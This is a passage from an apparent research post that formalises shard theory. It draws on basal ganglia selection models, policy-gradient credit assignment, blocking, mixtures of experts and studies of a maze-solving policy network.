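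That threshold matters for the test of additivity. Suppose two influences each add 0.2 to the salience of the cheese path, and nothing else is active. Either one alone leaves the motor gate at 0, but both together open it to 0.49. Measurements of movement vigour would show a large positive interaction, even though the contributions to salience add exactly. If each influence added 0.7 instead, either alone would open the gate fully and the second would make no difference, so the interaction would be negative. An interaction in behaviour can therefore come from the selection stage alone, and ruling that out would require recordings of the saliences.

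### Simulations and a foraging robot

An early version of the model could already switch between actions. In *The basal ganglia viewed as an action selection device*, Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave (1998) activated one channel with a salience of 0.6, then a second with 0.5, then a third with 0.8. The circuit selected the first, ignored the second and switched to the third. When they removed the inhibition from the globus pallidus to the subthalamic nucleus, activating the weaker second channel disturbed the selection of the first, and no channel was properly released. The 2001 model also reproduced patterns that experimenters had recorded in the globus pallidus and the output structures. This supports the model better than successful switching does, since many other mechanisms could also switch between actions.

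The later version with the loop through the thalamus shows hysteresis because releasing an action sends activity through the thalamus to the cortex, which raises that action's input. Prescott and colleagues tested about 10,000 pairs of saliences in this version, always activating one channel first, then gradually strengthening the other. The circuit fully released one action and blocked the rest in 79% of cases. It released one or more actions only partially in 17%, and released nothing in 4%.

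The circuit then controlled a small wheeled robot in a walled arena about half a metre across. The task imitated a hungry rat in an unfamiliar box, which keeps to the walls at first and later carries food back to a corner. The robot could look for a wall, follow one, look for a cylinder that stood for food, pick it up, or put it down in a lit corner. Its simulated fear fell with time, and its simulated hunger rose until it delivered a cylinder.

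The salience of each action was a weighted sum of what the robot sensed and how hungry and afraid it was. The weights for the two drives were:

| Action | Hunger | Fear |
|---|---|---|
| Look for a cylinder | 0.45 | −0.06 |
| Pick up a cylinder | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Look for a wall | 0 | 0.18 |
| Follow a wall | 0 | 0.21 |
| Put down a cylinder | 0.18 | 0 |

This is the additive model with salience in place of logits. Each column is a contribution, gated by the current level of its drive. When the robot is in the open with an empty gripper, fear is 1 and hunger is 0, the salience is 0.41 for looking for a wall and 0.18 for looking for a cylinder. If the two drives are reversed, the saliences are 0.23 and 0.69. The basal ganglia circuit replaces only the softmax that would normally follow.

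Some actions also added to their own salience once they had started. To pick up a cylinder, the robot first had to back away until it could no longer detect the cylinder. Without an extra 0.78 of salience during this manoeuvre, the robot might have abandoned the pickup.

Over five trials of five minutes, the circuit released exactly one action on 84% of time steps, released actions only partially on 10% and released nothing on 6%. On 10% of steps, the robot continued an action after another had become more salient, where a rule that always takes the most salient action would have switched. The additive equation can't produce this persistence because its logits depend only on the present state. An experimenter could test for persistence by bringing an agent to the same state by two routes, one on which cheese had been the stronger attraction until then and one on which the corner had been.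 A network with no memory would have to act the same way both times.

Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2024), in *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia*, varied the dopamine level, $\lambda$. In the simulation without a robot, a rival action needed up to 176% of the current action's salience to displace it, a form of hysteresis. The robot completed both parts of its task in all 30 trials with $\lambda$ between 0.20 and 0.28, and failed in different ways above and below that range.

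At a level of 0.03, the robot stood still for an average of 38 seconds in each two-minute trial, although it had reason to move. At 0.12, it usually stopped picking up the cylinder before raising its arm, then treated the lowered arm as an obstacle and circled slowly until the trial ended. At high levels, the circuit let through part of the movement command for a losing action. The robot adds partly released commands together, so it can end up with a movement that suits neither action. It had trouble following walls and often could not grasp a cylinder, and at 0.46 it failed every trial.

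Strong motivation helped the robot at low dopamine and hurt it at high dopamine. At a dopamine level of 0.15, the robot found a cylinder after an average of 67 seconds in successful trials and 52 seconds in failed ones. The later finds succeeded because hunger had by then made picking up the cylinder more salient. At 0.40 and 0.43, the robot found a cylinder after an average of 37 seconds in successful trials and 63 seconds in failed ones.

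With $\lambda$ at 0.31 or above, the robot stopped following the wall after about 32 seconds, compared with 45 seconds when Prescott and colleagues forced the circuit to release only the winning action. It stopped sooner because the rival action's leaked command pushed it slightly off course, so it lost sight of the wall and the salience of wall-following collapsed. Someone who looked only at behaviour could wrongly conclude that the rival action had suppressed wall-following inside the circuit. Two influences can thus interact through the world, and an experiment has to hold the agent's position fixed to rule this out.

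### Waiting until the evidence is good enough

The equations of the 2001 model describe a working circuit but don't explain why selection should take that form. Bogacz and Gurney (2007) gave a reason in *The Basal Ganglia and Cortex Implement Optimal Decision Making Between Alternative Actions*. They considered an animal that knows which action suits which situation but has only noisy evidence about the situation it is in, so it has to decide when to stop gathering evidence and act. For example, a monkey might see a cloud of moving dots and have to look in the direction in which most of them drift.

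Let $y_i$ be the salience of action $i$, which here means the evidence for it accumulated so far, multiplied by a gain. If exactly one action is right and all are equally likely at the start, the logarithm of the probability that action $i$ is right is

$$\log P_i = y_i - \log \sum_k e^{y_k}$$

which is the logarithm of a softmax. The best known procedure is to act as soon as one of these probabilities passes a threshold. As errors become rare, no other procedure reaches a decision faster for the same error rate. Neurons can't fire at negative rates, so the model's output neurons carry $-\log P_i$, and the circuit releases an action when its output falls low enough, just as the anatomy suggests.

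In this model, D1 cells in the striatum supply $-y_i$. The subthalamic nucleus and the globus pallidus together produce the second term if their activities follow

$$\mathrm{STN}_i = e^{\,y_i - \mathrm{GP}} \qquad \mathrm{GP} = T - \log T \qquad T = \sum_i \mathrm{STN}_i$$

Substituting the second equation into the first and summing over all actions gives $T = T\,e^{-T} \sum_i e^{y_i}$. Dividing by $T$ and taking logarithms gives $T = \log \sum_i e^{y_i}$, which is the term the output neurons need.

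Suppose the saliences of three actions grow by 1, 0.5 and 0 at every step, and the animal acts once the softmax probability of any action passes 0.9. The first action's probability is 0.51 after one step, 0.79 after three, 0.87 after four and 0.92 after five, so the animal acts on the fifth step. An agent that used the softmax as its policy would act on the first step and take one of the other two actions almost half the time. The animal in Bogacz and Gurney's model uses the same formula to decide whether it has enough evidence to act, and its choice is random only to the extent that its evidence is noisy.

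The derivation predicted that the firing rate of subthalamic neurons should rise exponentially with their input, which is unusual for neurons. The 2001 model had assumed a linear response. Bogacz and Gurney found that exponential curves fit seven published recordings from two laboratories well. They also expected a roughly linear response in the globus pallidus, which earlier measurements supported. This is fairly strong evidence, since they had derived the curves without using those data. But in these experiments the input was a current injected into a cell, and the same cells might respond differently to natural input in a living animal.

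The other argument was speed. Bogacz and Gurney simulated a choice among ten actions with a 1% error rate. A version of their circuit with an exactly linear globus pallidus decided in 607 milliseconds, or 545 after tuning. A model in which the accumulating neurons in the cortex inhibit one another took 628 milliseconds. A simple race model, which chooses the first action whose evidence reaches a fixed amount, took 676 milliseconds.

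Adding the same amount to every salience leaves the outputs of this model unchanged, as it does with a softmax, whereas the outputs of the 2001 model depend on the overall level of salience. Raising all saliences equally would therefore distinguish the two models experimentally, although both place the same computation in the same anatomy.

### Go and NoGo values

Both models treat salience as given. Anne Collins and Michael Frank's OpAL model (2014), short for opponent actor learning, describes how an animal could learn it. OpAL assigns the two kinds of striatal cell opposite jobs. D1 cells store a Go value $G$ for each action, which promotes it, and D2 cells store a NoGo value $N$, which holds it back. As *A cholinergic feedback circuit to regulate striatal population uncertainty* sets out, the probability of an action is a softmax of the weighted difference:

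$$p(a) \propto e^{\,\beta_G G(a) - \beta_N N(a)}$$

High dopamine raises $\beta_G$ relative to $\beta_N$, and low dopamine does the opposite. Each action's logit is again a sum of two gated contributions. Each gate has the same value for every action, and one of the contributions always lowers the logit.

A separate part of the model, the critic, keeps an estimate $V$ of the reward to expect. The prediction error $\delta = r - V$ is positive when a reward $r$ is better than that, and *Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia* gives the changes that follow:

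$$G \leftarrow G + \alpha\, G\, \delta \qquad\qquad N \leftarrow N - \alpha\, N\, \delta$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. A pleasant surprise strengthens Go and weakens NoGo, and a disappointment does the reverse.

Storing two values that always move in opposite directions would be wasteful without the factors $G$ and $N$ in the updates. If both values started at 1, then after any series of errors $G$ would be $1 + \alpha\sum\delta$ and $N$ would be $1 - \alpha\sum\delta$. The score of an action would be $(\beta_G + \beta_N)\,\alpha\sum\delta$ plus a constant, so moving weight from $\beta_N$ to $\beta_G$ would not affect choice. With the factors, large values change faster than small ones, so Go values differ more among good actions and NoGo values differ more among bad ones.

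Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.1 and each action has produced ten prediction errors of the same size. The weights $\beta_G$ and $\beta_N$ are 0.5 and 1.5 under low dopamine, 1 and 1 when balanced, and 1.5 and 0.5 under high dopamine. The chance of choosing the better of two actions is then:

| Errors that the two actions produced | Low dopamine | Balanced | High dopamine |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and +0.5 | 70% | 77% | 83% |
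| −0.5 and −1 | 83% | 77% | 70% |

High dopamine makes an animal better at telling good options apart and worse at telling bad ones apart. One gate on a single stored value couldn't do this, because it would improve or worsen both comparisons together.

Judging by the table, an animal should also adjust its dopamine to its surroundings. OpAL*, the version in *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency for learning*, adds this adjustment. Dopamine rises where rewards are plentiful, so that choice relies on Go values, and falls where they are scarce, so that it relies on NoGo values. For a shard theorist, this is a context gate that responds to how well things have been going in general, not to any feature of the situation in which a particular shard was reinforced.

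### How well the models fit the brain

Evidence for channels is good. *A New Framework for Cortico-Striatal Plasticity* describes separate regions for the arm, leg and face throughout the basal ganglia, with smaller zones inside them for particular movements. It also describes recordings in which output neurons for the same action lie close together. The idea that the output acts as a brake also has direct support. Redgrave and colleagues describe experiments that silenced output neurons in rats with an injected drug. The rats could not resist turning towards and biting anything that touched their whiskers, and they did not get used to the touch.

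It is much less clear that the basal ganglia pick a single winner. The textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* favours the view that they make graded adjustments to many movement pathways at once, and that the final choice happens downstream. If so, the basal ganglia would act more like a set of graded contributions than a switch, and the additive model would describe them better than the 2001 model does.

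Researchers also disagree about what each of the two kinds of striatal cell does. In mice that had learned a choice task, recordings and manipulations of each cell type indicated that the direct pathway, which starts from D1 cells, affects choice linearly, as a weighted Go value would. The effect of the indirect pathway, which starts from D2 cells, followed an inverted U, whereas a NoGo value with a fixed negative weight would push choice in only one direction. In monkeys the two pathways overlap heavily. Girard, Lienard and colleagues (2020), in *A biologically constrained spiking neural network model of the primate basal ganglia*, built this overlap into a simulation of individual neurons and found that the circuit could still select actions. Selection therefore doesn't require separate pathways, although a model that stores Go values in one and NoGo values in the other might require them.

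*Many roads to minimizing regret* (Hewson, Jaskir and Frank, 2025) compares OpAL* with a rival model that Wang and colleagues published in 2024. In the rival model, the two pathways represent an action's average reward and how much that reward varies. Dopamine signals novelty and encourages the animal to explore options it is unsure about. The model accounts for recordings and behaviour, and it beat several simpler models when tuned to each task. The two models should make different predictions for an unfamiliar place with few rewards. Dopamine would rise there because of the novelty in Wang and colleagues' model, but fall in OpAL*.

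The 2001 model's anatomy is also out of date, because it has one kind of cell in the globus pallidus and neuroscientists now know of at least two, with different inputs and targets. Humphries and Gurney admit that the model was flawed from the start but defend it as useful, pointing to the many later models that built on it.

### Saliences, plans and shards

The channels in these models stand for actions, while shards are influences on actions. Hunger in the robot affects three channels, and each channel receives contributions from several sources. Evidence that channels compete therefore does not show how many separate influences affect them. A single planner that computed a value for each action and sent those values to the basal ganglia would produce the same competition.

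Most of shard theory's claims concern the stage before actions compete, and these models explain less about that stage. Prescott and colleagues set the robot's weights by hand and adjusted them while watching it. Bogacz and Gurney assume that the animal has finished learning. OpAL learns its values, but it takes the current situation as given and doesn't specify which features of it should count. The best hint about context comes from the striatum. According to Prescott and colleagues, a striatal cell can have up to 30,000 connections, but only a few from any one source, and it fires only when many of them are active together. Such a cell could filter for a particular combination of circumstances, much like a gate that opens only in situations similar to those in which reinforcement occurred.

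The equations also don't contain predicted outcomes. The robot picks up a cylinder by running through a fixed sequence of movements, and nothing in it represents the corner where the cylinder will end up. Redgrave and colleagues extend their theory to competition for cognitive resources, and Prescott and colleagues suggest that the same circuits might select which items to hold in working memory. A juice shard that brings juice to mind could in principle win such a competition, but the agent would still need a world model to turn that memory into a plan.

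Millidge interpreted shard theory for machine learning and saw some of the competition the theory describes in the Go and NoGo pathways of the basal ganglia. But Millidge noted that the brain seems to separate choosing an action from carrying it out. The basal ganglia mostly choose the action, while the motor cortex and other regions contain the circuitry for the movement, apparently with less competition among themselves. A shard in Millidge's sense implements a whole behaviour, so it would span both functions.

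People often have to suppress one response to give another. In the Stroop task, they must name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, and the urge to read the word interferes. Millidge did not regard such conflicts as conclusive evidence for shards. They might instead arise from disagreement between two general systems, one that produces a stored response immediately and one that works out an answer on the spot.

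## How reinforcement changes the contributions and their gates

Most of the models so far describe agents that have finished learning. But Pope and Turner define a shard partly by its history, so a formal model should also show how a reward creates an influence, strengthens it or changes the contexts that activate it. OpAL does this for Go and NoGo values. For influences that add to logits, we can derive these effects from the standard rule for training a policy.

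### What one reward changes

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a family of learning rules called REINFORCE. After the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and receives reward $r$, every adjustable number $\theta$ in the network changes by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - \bar r)\,\frac{\partial \log \pi(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta}$$

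Here $\alpha$ is again the learning rate, and $\bar r$ is a baseline, often a running average of past rewards. Williams proved that the average step never points towards lower expected reward, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action the agent has just taken.

In the additive model, $\pi$ is the softmax of the gated sum. Differentiating its logarithm gives one rule for contributions and another for gates:

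$$\Delta u_i(s,b) = \alpha\,(r - \bar r)\; g_i(s)\,\big(\mathbf{1}[b = a] - \pi(b \mid s)\big)$$

$$\Delta g_i(s) = \alpha\,(r - \bar r)\,\Big(u_i(s,a) - \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, u_i(s,b)\Big)$$

$\mathbf{1}[b=a]$ is 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others. An influence's score for the chosen action therefore changes in proportion to the product of the reward above baseline, the gate, and one minus that action's current probability. The gate rises if the influence scored the rewarded action higher than it scores the policy's actions on average.

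Suppose the mouse at the fork has gates of 1 for cheese and 0.2 for the corner, so that it takes the cheese path 54% of the time. It takes that path and receives a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a baseline of 0, the changes are:

| | Cheese influence | Corner influence |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the cheese path | +0.046 | +0.009 |
| Score for the corner path | −0.002 | −0.0004 |
| Score for the shared path | −0.044 | −0.009 |
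| Gate | +0.046 | −0.156 |

The corner influence opposed the rewarded action, so the update makes the influence slightly more favourable to the cheese path and lowers its gate from 0.2 to 0.04. The verbal theory doesn't determine which of these changes should happen. Here the gate changes much more, but the balance depends on the relative scale of the gate and the contribution, which can't be inferred from behaviour. Doubling a gate and halving its contribution leaves behaviour unchanged, but makes the contribution learn twice as fast and the gate half as fast. Two agents that behave identically now can therefore respond differently to the same reward.

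Reinforcement doesn't change an influence's action scores while its gate is 0, although the gate can still rise if those scores already favour the rewarded action. A sigmoid gate rises slowly when it is nearly closed, because the change in its affinity contains an extra factor of $g(1-g)$, which is only about 0.02 when $g$ is 0.02. If a new influence has a closed gate and no preferences among actions, both updates are exactly zero. In a real network, random initial weights have to supply the first small preference.

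The same rule shows how learning in one context affects others. If each influence has the same action scores in every state, a reward in state $s$ changes the logits in another state $s'$ in proportion to $\sum_i g_i(s)\,g_i(s')$, so learning transfers more between states that open the same gates. This makes precise the claim that reinforcement strengthens a computation in the context where it ran. For example, the reward at the fork raises the cheese path's logit there by 0.048 through the changed scores, but by only 0.009 in a state where only the corner influence is fully active.

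When a single reward arrives at the end of an episode, Williams's rule multiplies it by the sum of the derivatives from every step. If the mouse walks a pointless loop and then finds the cheese, the rule applies the same reward to the loop and the final turn. It can distinguish their effects only through further episodes, some with the loop and some without.

### Blocking

The factor $1 - \pi(a \mid s)$ slows learning as behaviour becomes reliable. A rewarded action that the agent already takes 99% of the time is reinforced one-fiftieth as strongly as it would be at 50%. This slowdown can prevent later influences from forming.

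Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. An animal first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then adds a tone, so that both signals come before the food. When later tested with the tone alone, the animal responds much more weakly than one trained with both signals from the start. Leon Kamin demonstrated this in rats in the late 1960s, using shocks instead of food.

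The additive model produces blocking too. Suppose food is always behind the left of two doors. A light opens the gate of one influence, and a tone opens the gate of another. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the average update applied on every trial, the mouse needs about 540 trials with the light alone to choose the left door 99% of the time. After 100 more trials with the light and tone together, it chooses the left door 54% of the time when it hears the tone alone, hardly better than chance. Without the earlier training, a mouse given 100 trials with both signals chooses the left door 85% of the time when it hears the tone alone.

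The order of an agent's experiences therefore affects which shards it has. If the cheese has always been in the corner, a mouse that first learned to head for the corner gains little more by noticing cheese. Training in mazes where the corner habit fails would restart the learning. More of the same training would also help, but slowly. After another 540 trials with both signals instead of 100, the agent would choose the left door 64% of the time when it hears only the tone. A bonus for unpredictable behaviour wouldn't prevent blocking. Once the policy is optimal for reward and bonus together, the average push on every logit is zero, so further training doesn't strengthen a new shard on average.

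Blocking in animals may have a different cause. In the best-known account, published by Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner in 1972, learning stops when the animal correctly predicts the reward, whereas in the policy-gradient model it stops when the animal reliably takes the action. Tripling the food when the tone first appears would distinguish the two explanations. The food would then exceed the prediction, so on Rescorla and Wagner's account the tone should gain strength quickly. In the policy-gradient model, the surplus is still multiplied by 0.01, so the tone would gain very little.

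Other formalisms imply different patterns of learning. In Q-decomposition, each value function learns from its own reward, so a good corner habit doesn't stop the cheese function from learning the value of cheese. In W-learning, the influences that didn't select the action update their bids, so an influence can learn at the times when it has no control. Successor features improve on every trip, rewarded or not. If a cheese influence grew in a network whose behaviour was already near perfect, that would be evidence against the plain policy-gradient account, or evidence of some training signal besides the reward.

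### Specialists and collaborators

A mixture divides credit in another way. If expert $i$ has weight $w_i$, the chance that it was the one that produced the chosen action is its responsibility:

$$h_i = \frac{w_i\, \pi_i(a \mid s)}{\sum_j w_j\, \pi_j(a \mid s)}$$

Differentiating the logarithm of the mixture, with softmax gates whose affinities are $m_i$, gives

$$\Delta u_i(s,b) = \alpha\,(r - \bar r)\, h_i\,\big(\mathbf{1}[b=a] - \pi_i(b \mid s)\big) \qquad \Delta m_i = \alpha\,(r - \bar r)\,(h_i - w_i)$$

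Suppose both influences at the fork are fully active, or have equal weights in the mixture, and the mouse again earns a reward of 1 on the cheese path:

| Change in score for the cheese path | Sum of logits | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese influence | +0.093 | +0.030 |
| Corner influence | +0.093 | +0.001 |

In the mixture, the cheese influence has 98.6% of the responsibility, so the corner influence keeps its old preferences almost intact. The cheese influence's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.52, and it will get a still larger share of the credit next time. In the sum, both influences receive the same push, even though one of them nearly vetoed the action. (The corner gate falls sharply as well, from 1 to 0.68.)

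The mixture's rule produces specialists when it is applied many times. *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* (Nowlan and Hinton, 1991) describes two effects that reinforce each other. Experts that do better than average on a case gain weight there, and each expert improves most on the cases where its weight is already high. By the end of training, the gating network nearly always gives one expert a weight close to 1 for a given case.

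Nowlan and Hinton tested this on recordings of ten vowels by 75 speakers. The experts received only two frequencies from each vowel, and in one version the gating network received only the speaker's identity. The experts divided the speakers roughly into men, women and children without being given those labels. One expert handled 84% of the men and another handled 87% of the children. The women were divided more evenly, with 43% going to one expert and 29% to the one that handled most of the children. When every network received only the frequencies, the mixture misclassified 15% of vowels from new speakers and a single network misclassified 23%.

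The gate in this experiment learned which contexts belong together, much as shard theory requires. But the networks learned from correct answers, which give far more information than a reward for the action an agent tried. The gate also became nearly all-or-nothing, so the experiment offers little support for the idea that several shards act together with graded strengths.

Jacobs and colleagues explain why blending has the opposite effect. If a system averages its experts' outputs before comparing them with the right answer, each expert learns to cancel the error left by all the others. According to lecture notes from the University of Toronto, this can move an expert's prediction further from the right answer. If the right answer is 10 and two experts predict 12 and 4, their average of 8 is too low, so training raises both predictions, even though 12 is already too high.

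A sum of logits has the same coupling, because the update for every influence contains the whole agent's policy. If a corner influence always subtracts 3.4 from the cheese path's logit, the cheese influence has to grow until it adds well over 3.4. If the corner influence is then removed, the cheese influence is stronger than it needs to be. The coupling appears only where both gates are open, so influences that were rarely active together during training should be easier to separate.

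Joint training prevents some double counting. After 100 trials with the light and tone together, the mouse chooses the left door 85% of the time when it gets either signal alone and 97% of the time when it gets both. If each signal alone had led it to choose that door 97% of the time, both together would have done so 99.9% of the time. So if one shard responds to the sight of cheese and another to its smell, the two together will make the agent overconfident only if it learned them separately.

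### Shards as directions in training updates

These rules start from influences that a theorist has already named. Jacob Drori's 2025 post *Operationalizing the definition of a shard* proposes finding shards from the training process instead. Drori treats the computations that a context activates as directions in parameter space, which has one dimension for each of the network's weights. Two reinforcement events count as similar, and so as sources of the same shard, if the weight changes they cause fall into the same cluster.

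Because one update might belong to several clusters, Drori suggested a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each input as a sum of a few of them:

$$\Delta\theta_t \approx \sum_k c_{t,k}\, d_k$$

Here $\Delta\theta_t$ is the update at training step $t$, and most of the coefficients $c_{t,k}$ are zero. Each direction $d_k$ would be a shard.

Drori named three obstacles. The updates take up too much memory, the autoencoder needs too many parameters, and a sum of about a hundred directions may not be enough to rebuild an update. For a model with 7 billion weights, a single update at two bytes per weight fills 14 gigabytes, and a dictionary of 10,000 directions contains 70 trillion numbers. Drori proposed studying only some of the weights, training the autoencoder during reinforcement learning so that it needs only recent updates, and storing its directions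 in a compressed, low-rank form. Drori also hoped that updates are simple enough in practice to be rebuilt from about a hundred directions.

All of this is a proposal. Drori ran no experiment but suggested that someone try it, and nobody appears to have published an attempt.

The additive model suggests what an attempt might find. A reward changes each contribution in proportion to its gate, so if few gates are open, the update is a sum of a few blocks, one per influence. Sparse autoencoders are designed to recover this kind of structure. But two influences that are always active together would show up as a single direction, and an influence that already produces reliable behaviour would hardly show up, since its updates are close to zero. The method would therefore be better at detecting shards that are still growing than at listing all the shards an agent has. And if reinforcement learning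 mostly strengthens circuits that a language model already had, as many researchers expect, a direction might describe the change to a circuit rather than the circuit itself.

### How simple the updates are

Drori's hope was based on *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which compared published language models before and after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, whereas training on example answers usually left only 6% to 15% unchanged. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, over 90% of the final weights matched those of the original run.

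Later work makes this look less like evidence of small, separate circuits. Many of these models store weights in bfloat16, a number format so coarse that a weight of 0.1 changes only when its updates add up to roughly 0.0004. A typical step in reinforcement learning is about a hundred times smaller. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of weights receive a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99% stay the same after rounding.

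Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a measure better suited to bfloat16 and found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged. Most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. Five runs from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms, changed the same weights more often than chance would predict, so rounding isn't the whole explanation. Zhu and colleagues attribute this overlap to the starting model's structure, not to what the reward was for.

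Even perfect sparsity of this kind would not remove Drori's obstacle, which depends on how many directions recur across updates. A thousand updates that each change 1% of the weights may need a thousand directions, and an update that changes every weight can still be a multiple of one direction.

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) splits the total change in each weight matrix into rank-one parts and tests how well the largest part works alone. Each part reads one direction in the matrix's input and writes one direction in its output. According to *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026), the largest part accounts for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. This and Mukherjee and colleagues' earlier finding that the changes have nearly full rank can both be true, because rank counts every part, however small.

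If one direction dominates a whole training run, an autoencoder might rebuild the updates easily but find only one "shard". But a run that rewarded only reasoning may have had only one to find, so a better test would reward several unrelated behaviours in different contexts. The directions may also differ between runs. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that different models trained by reinforcement learning move in different directions, whereas models trained on example answers converge on shared directions.

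### Taking trained networks apart

Researchers have made more progress on the other half of the definition, the computations that a context activates. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets out three requirements for splitting a network into components: they must add up to the network's weights, as few as possible should matter for any one input, and each should be simple. L3D, the method Drori had in mind for compressing the autoencoder, is closer to the study of training because it reconstructs the gradients of individual examples instead of the weights (*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, 2025). Its designers tested it on four toy models in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025).

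In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) decomposed an entire small language model, with 67 million parameters, by splitting its weight matrices into rank-one pieces. They trained a second network to give each piece an importance between 0 and 1 at every position in a text. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each position. One piece responds to words such as "and", "or" and "but".

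The importance values resemble gates but must meet a stricter test, because weakening or removing the unimportant pieces in any combination should not change the output. When Braun and colleagues weakened them at random, the model's prediction error rose from 2.71 to 2.84, the original model's error after about a quarter of its training. The most harmful combination found in 20 steps of searching did moderate damage, and the one found in 160 steps destroyed the model's predictions. The pieces are therefore only approximately separable, though Braun and colleagues doubt that complete resistance to such a search would be desirable.

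Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, worked with larger models, up to 8 billion parameters, but decomposed one weight matrix at a time. They approximate the matrix's output for an input $x$ as

$$\hat y = \sum_c g_c\,(v_c \cdot x)\, u_c$$

where component $c$ reads the direction $v_c$, writes the direction $u_c$ and has a gate $g_c$ of 0 or 1. This is the additive model again, applied inside the network instead of to its action scores. To check whether the components were meaningful, Cao and colleagues gave a language model four passages that activated one component and a fifth that belonged to another. In a matrix from a 2-billion-parameter model, it picked out the odd passage 62% of the time. For components found by Braun and colleagues' method in the same matrix, it did no better than the 20% expected from guessing.

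Training can also build gated contributions directly. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) describes a small add-on to a language model in which each unit has one direction that determines when it switches on and another that it adds to the model's activations. Training on a task sets both directions. But the designers chose this form in advance, so its success doesn't show that ordinary reinforcement learning would produce it.

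None of these decompositions traces a component to the rewards that formed it. Braun and colleagues' model had only learned to predict text. One way to make that link would be to decompose a network before and after reinforcement learning and see which components changed, and in which contexts they are active. Cao and colleagues suggest such a comparison for fine-tuned models in general but leave it to future work.

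The method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* might miss the influences that matter most. In the paper's forum discussion, a commenter worried that the method depends on each component mattering for only a small share of tokens, whereas a circuit for pursuing some outcome through a long text could be active on many of them. A shard that keeps an agent heading for the same goal throughout an episode would be such a circuit.

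## Tests of additive composition in a maze-solving network

The mouse at the fork has a real counterpart in a neural network that Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained to steer a simulated mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. A team that Turner supervised later searched this network for shards. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team suppressed the mouse's pursuit of cheese, strengthened its attraction to a corner, and did both at once. These interventions were the first test of whether two influences inside a trained network combine by addition, although the team had not designed them to measure an interaction.

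### The network

The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters over a picture, and each filter produces a channel, a grid of activations showing where the filter responded. At every step, the network receives a 64×64-pixel picture of the whole maze and either moves the mouse in one of four directions or leaves it in place. It has no memory of earlier steps. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner, and because the mazes contain no loops, there is only one direct route between any two squares.

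In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5-by-5 block of squares in the maze, and reaching it earned a reward of 10. By the end of training, the mouse found the cheese nearly every time. When the experimenters put the cheese elsewhere, the network sent the mouse to the cheese in some mazes and to the top-right corner in others. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks this way, each with a cheese region of a different size. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the one with the 5-by-5 region.

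Seeking the cheese and seeking the top-right corner don't explain all of this network's behavior. In some mazes the mouse goes to neither, and in one it settles far below the top-right region. The team first treated such cases as exceptions, then decided that the network's goals went beyond those two. An additive model of the network would need more terms, and an experiment that only switches the cheese and corner terms on or off has to treat any other influences as background.

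### What the choice depends on

Mini and colleagues ran the mouse once in each of 10,000 mazes. They kept the 5,239 runs in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the mouse had to choose at a decision square, where the route to the cheese leaves the route to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression, which models the log-odds of an outcome as a weighted sum of measurements, was right 82.4% of the time using only three distances, reducing the errors by more than a third.

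| Distance | Coefficient | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | −1.41 | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | −0.58 | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.52 | 81.7% |

All three coefficients are negative, so the mouse is less likely to get the cheese when any of these distances is larger. A context gate on the cheese influence would produce this pattern if it opened more widely in situations that resembled training, where the mouse usually approached cheese that was near both itself and the corner. But the mouse's choices reveal only the difference between the cheese and corner influences, so the same coefficients would appear if distance strengthened the corner influence and left the cheese influence unchanged. Mini and colleagues also warn against reading much into the sizes of the coefficients, and rely on their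 signs.

The evidence is strongest for the number of steps to the cheese. In mazes edited to lengthen the route without changing the straight-line distances, the mouse became far less likely to set off towards the cheese at the decision square. This rules out the explanation that a mouse whose moves are partly random has more chances to go astray on a longer route.

The evidence is weakest for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. This distance is closely correlated with the number of steps, and leaving it out did not reduce accuracy in a second batch of 10,000 runs. The published table for a larger regression with six distances lists its coefficient as +0.52, but according to the text its sign never flipped, so one of the two is presumably a misprint. Across 13 of the 15 networks, its coefficient was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one. The other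 two distances had negative coefficients in all 13.

This matters because the main rival to gated shards is a simple utility function. Suppose the agent assigns a fixed value $V_c$ to the cheese and $V_k$ to the corner, and discounts each by the number of steps to it, $d_c$ or $d_k$. Its preference for the cheese then depends on

$$\log \frac{\gamma^{d_c}\, V_c}{\gamma^{d_k}\, V_k} = \log\frac{V_c}{V_k} + (d_k - d_c)\,\log\frac{1}{\gamma}$$

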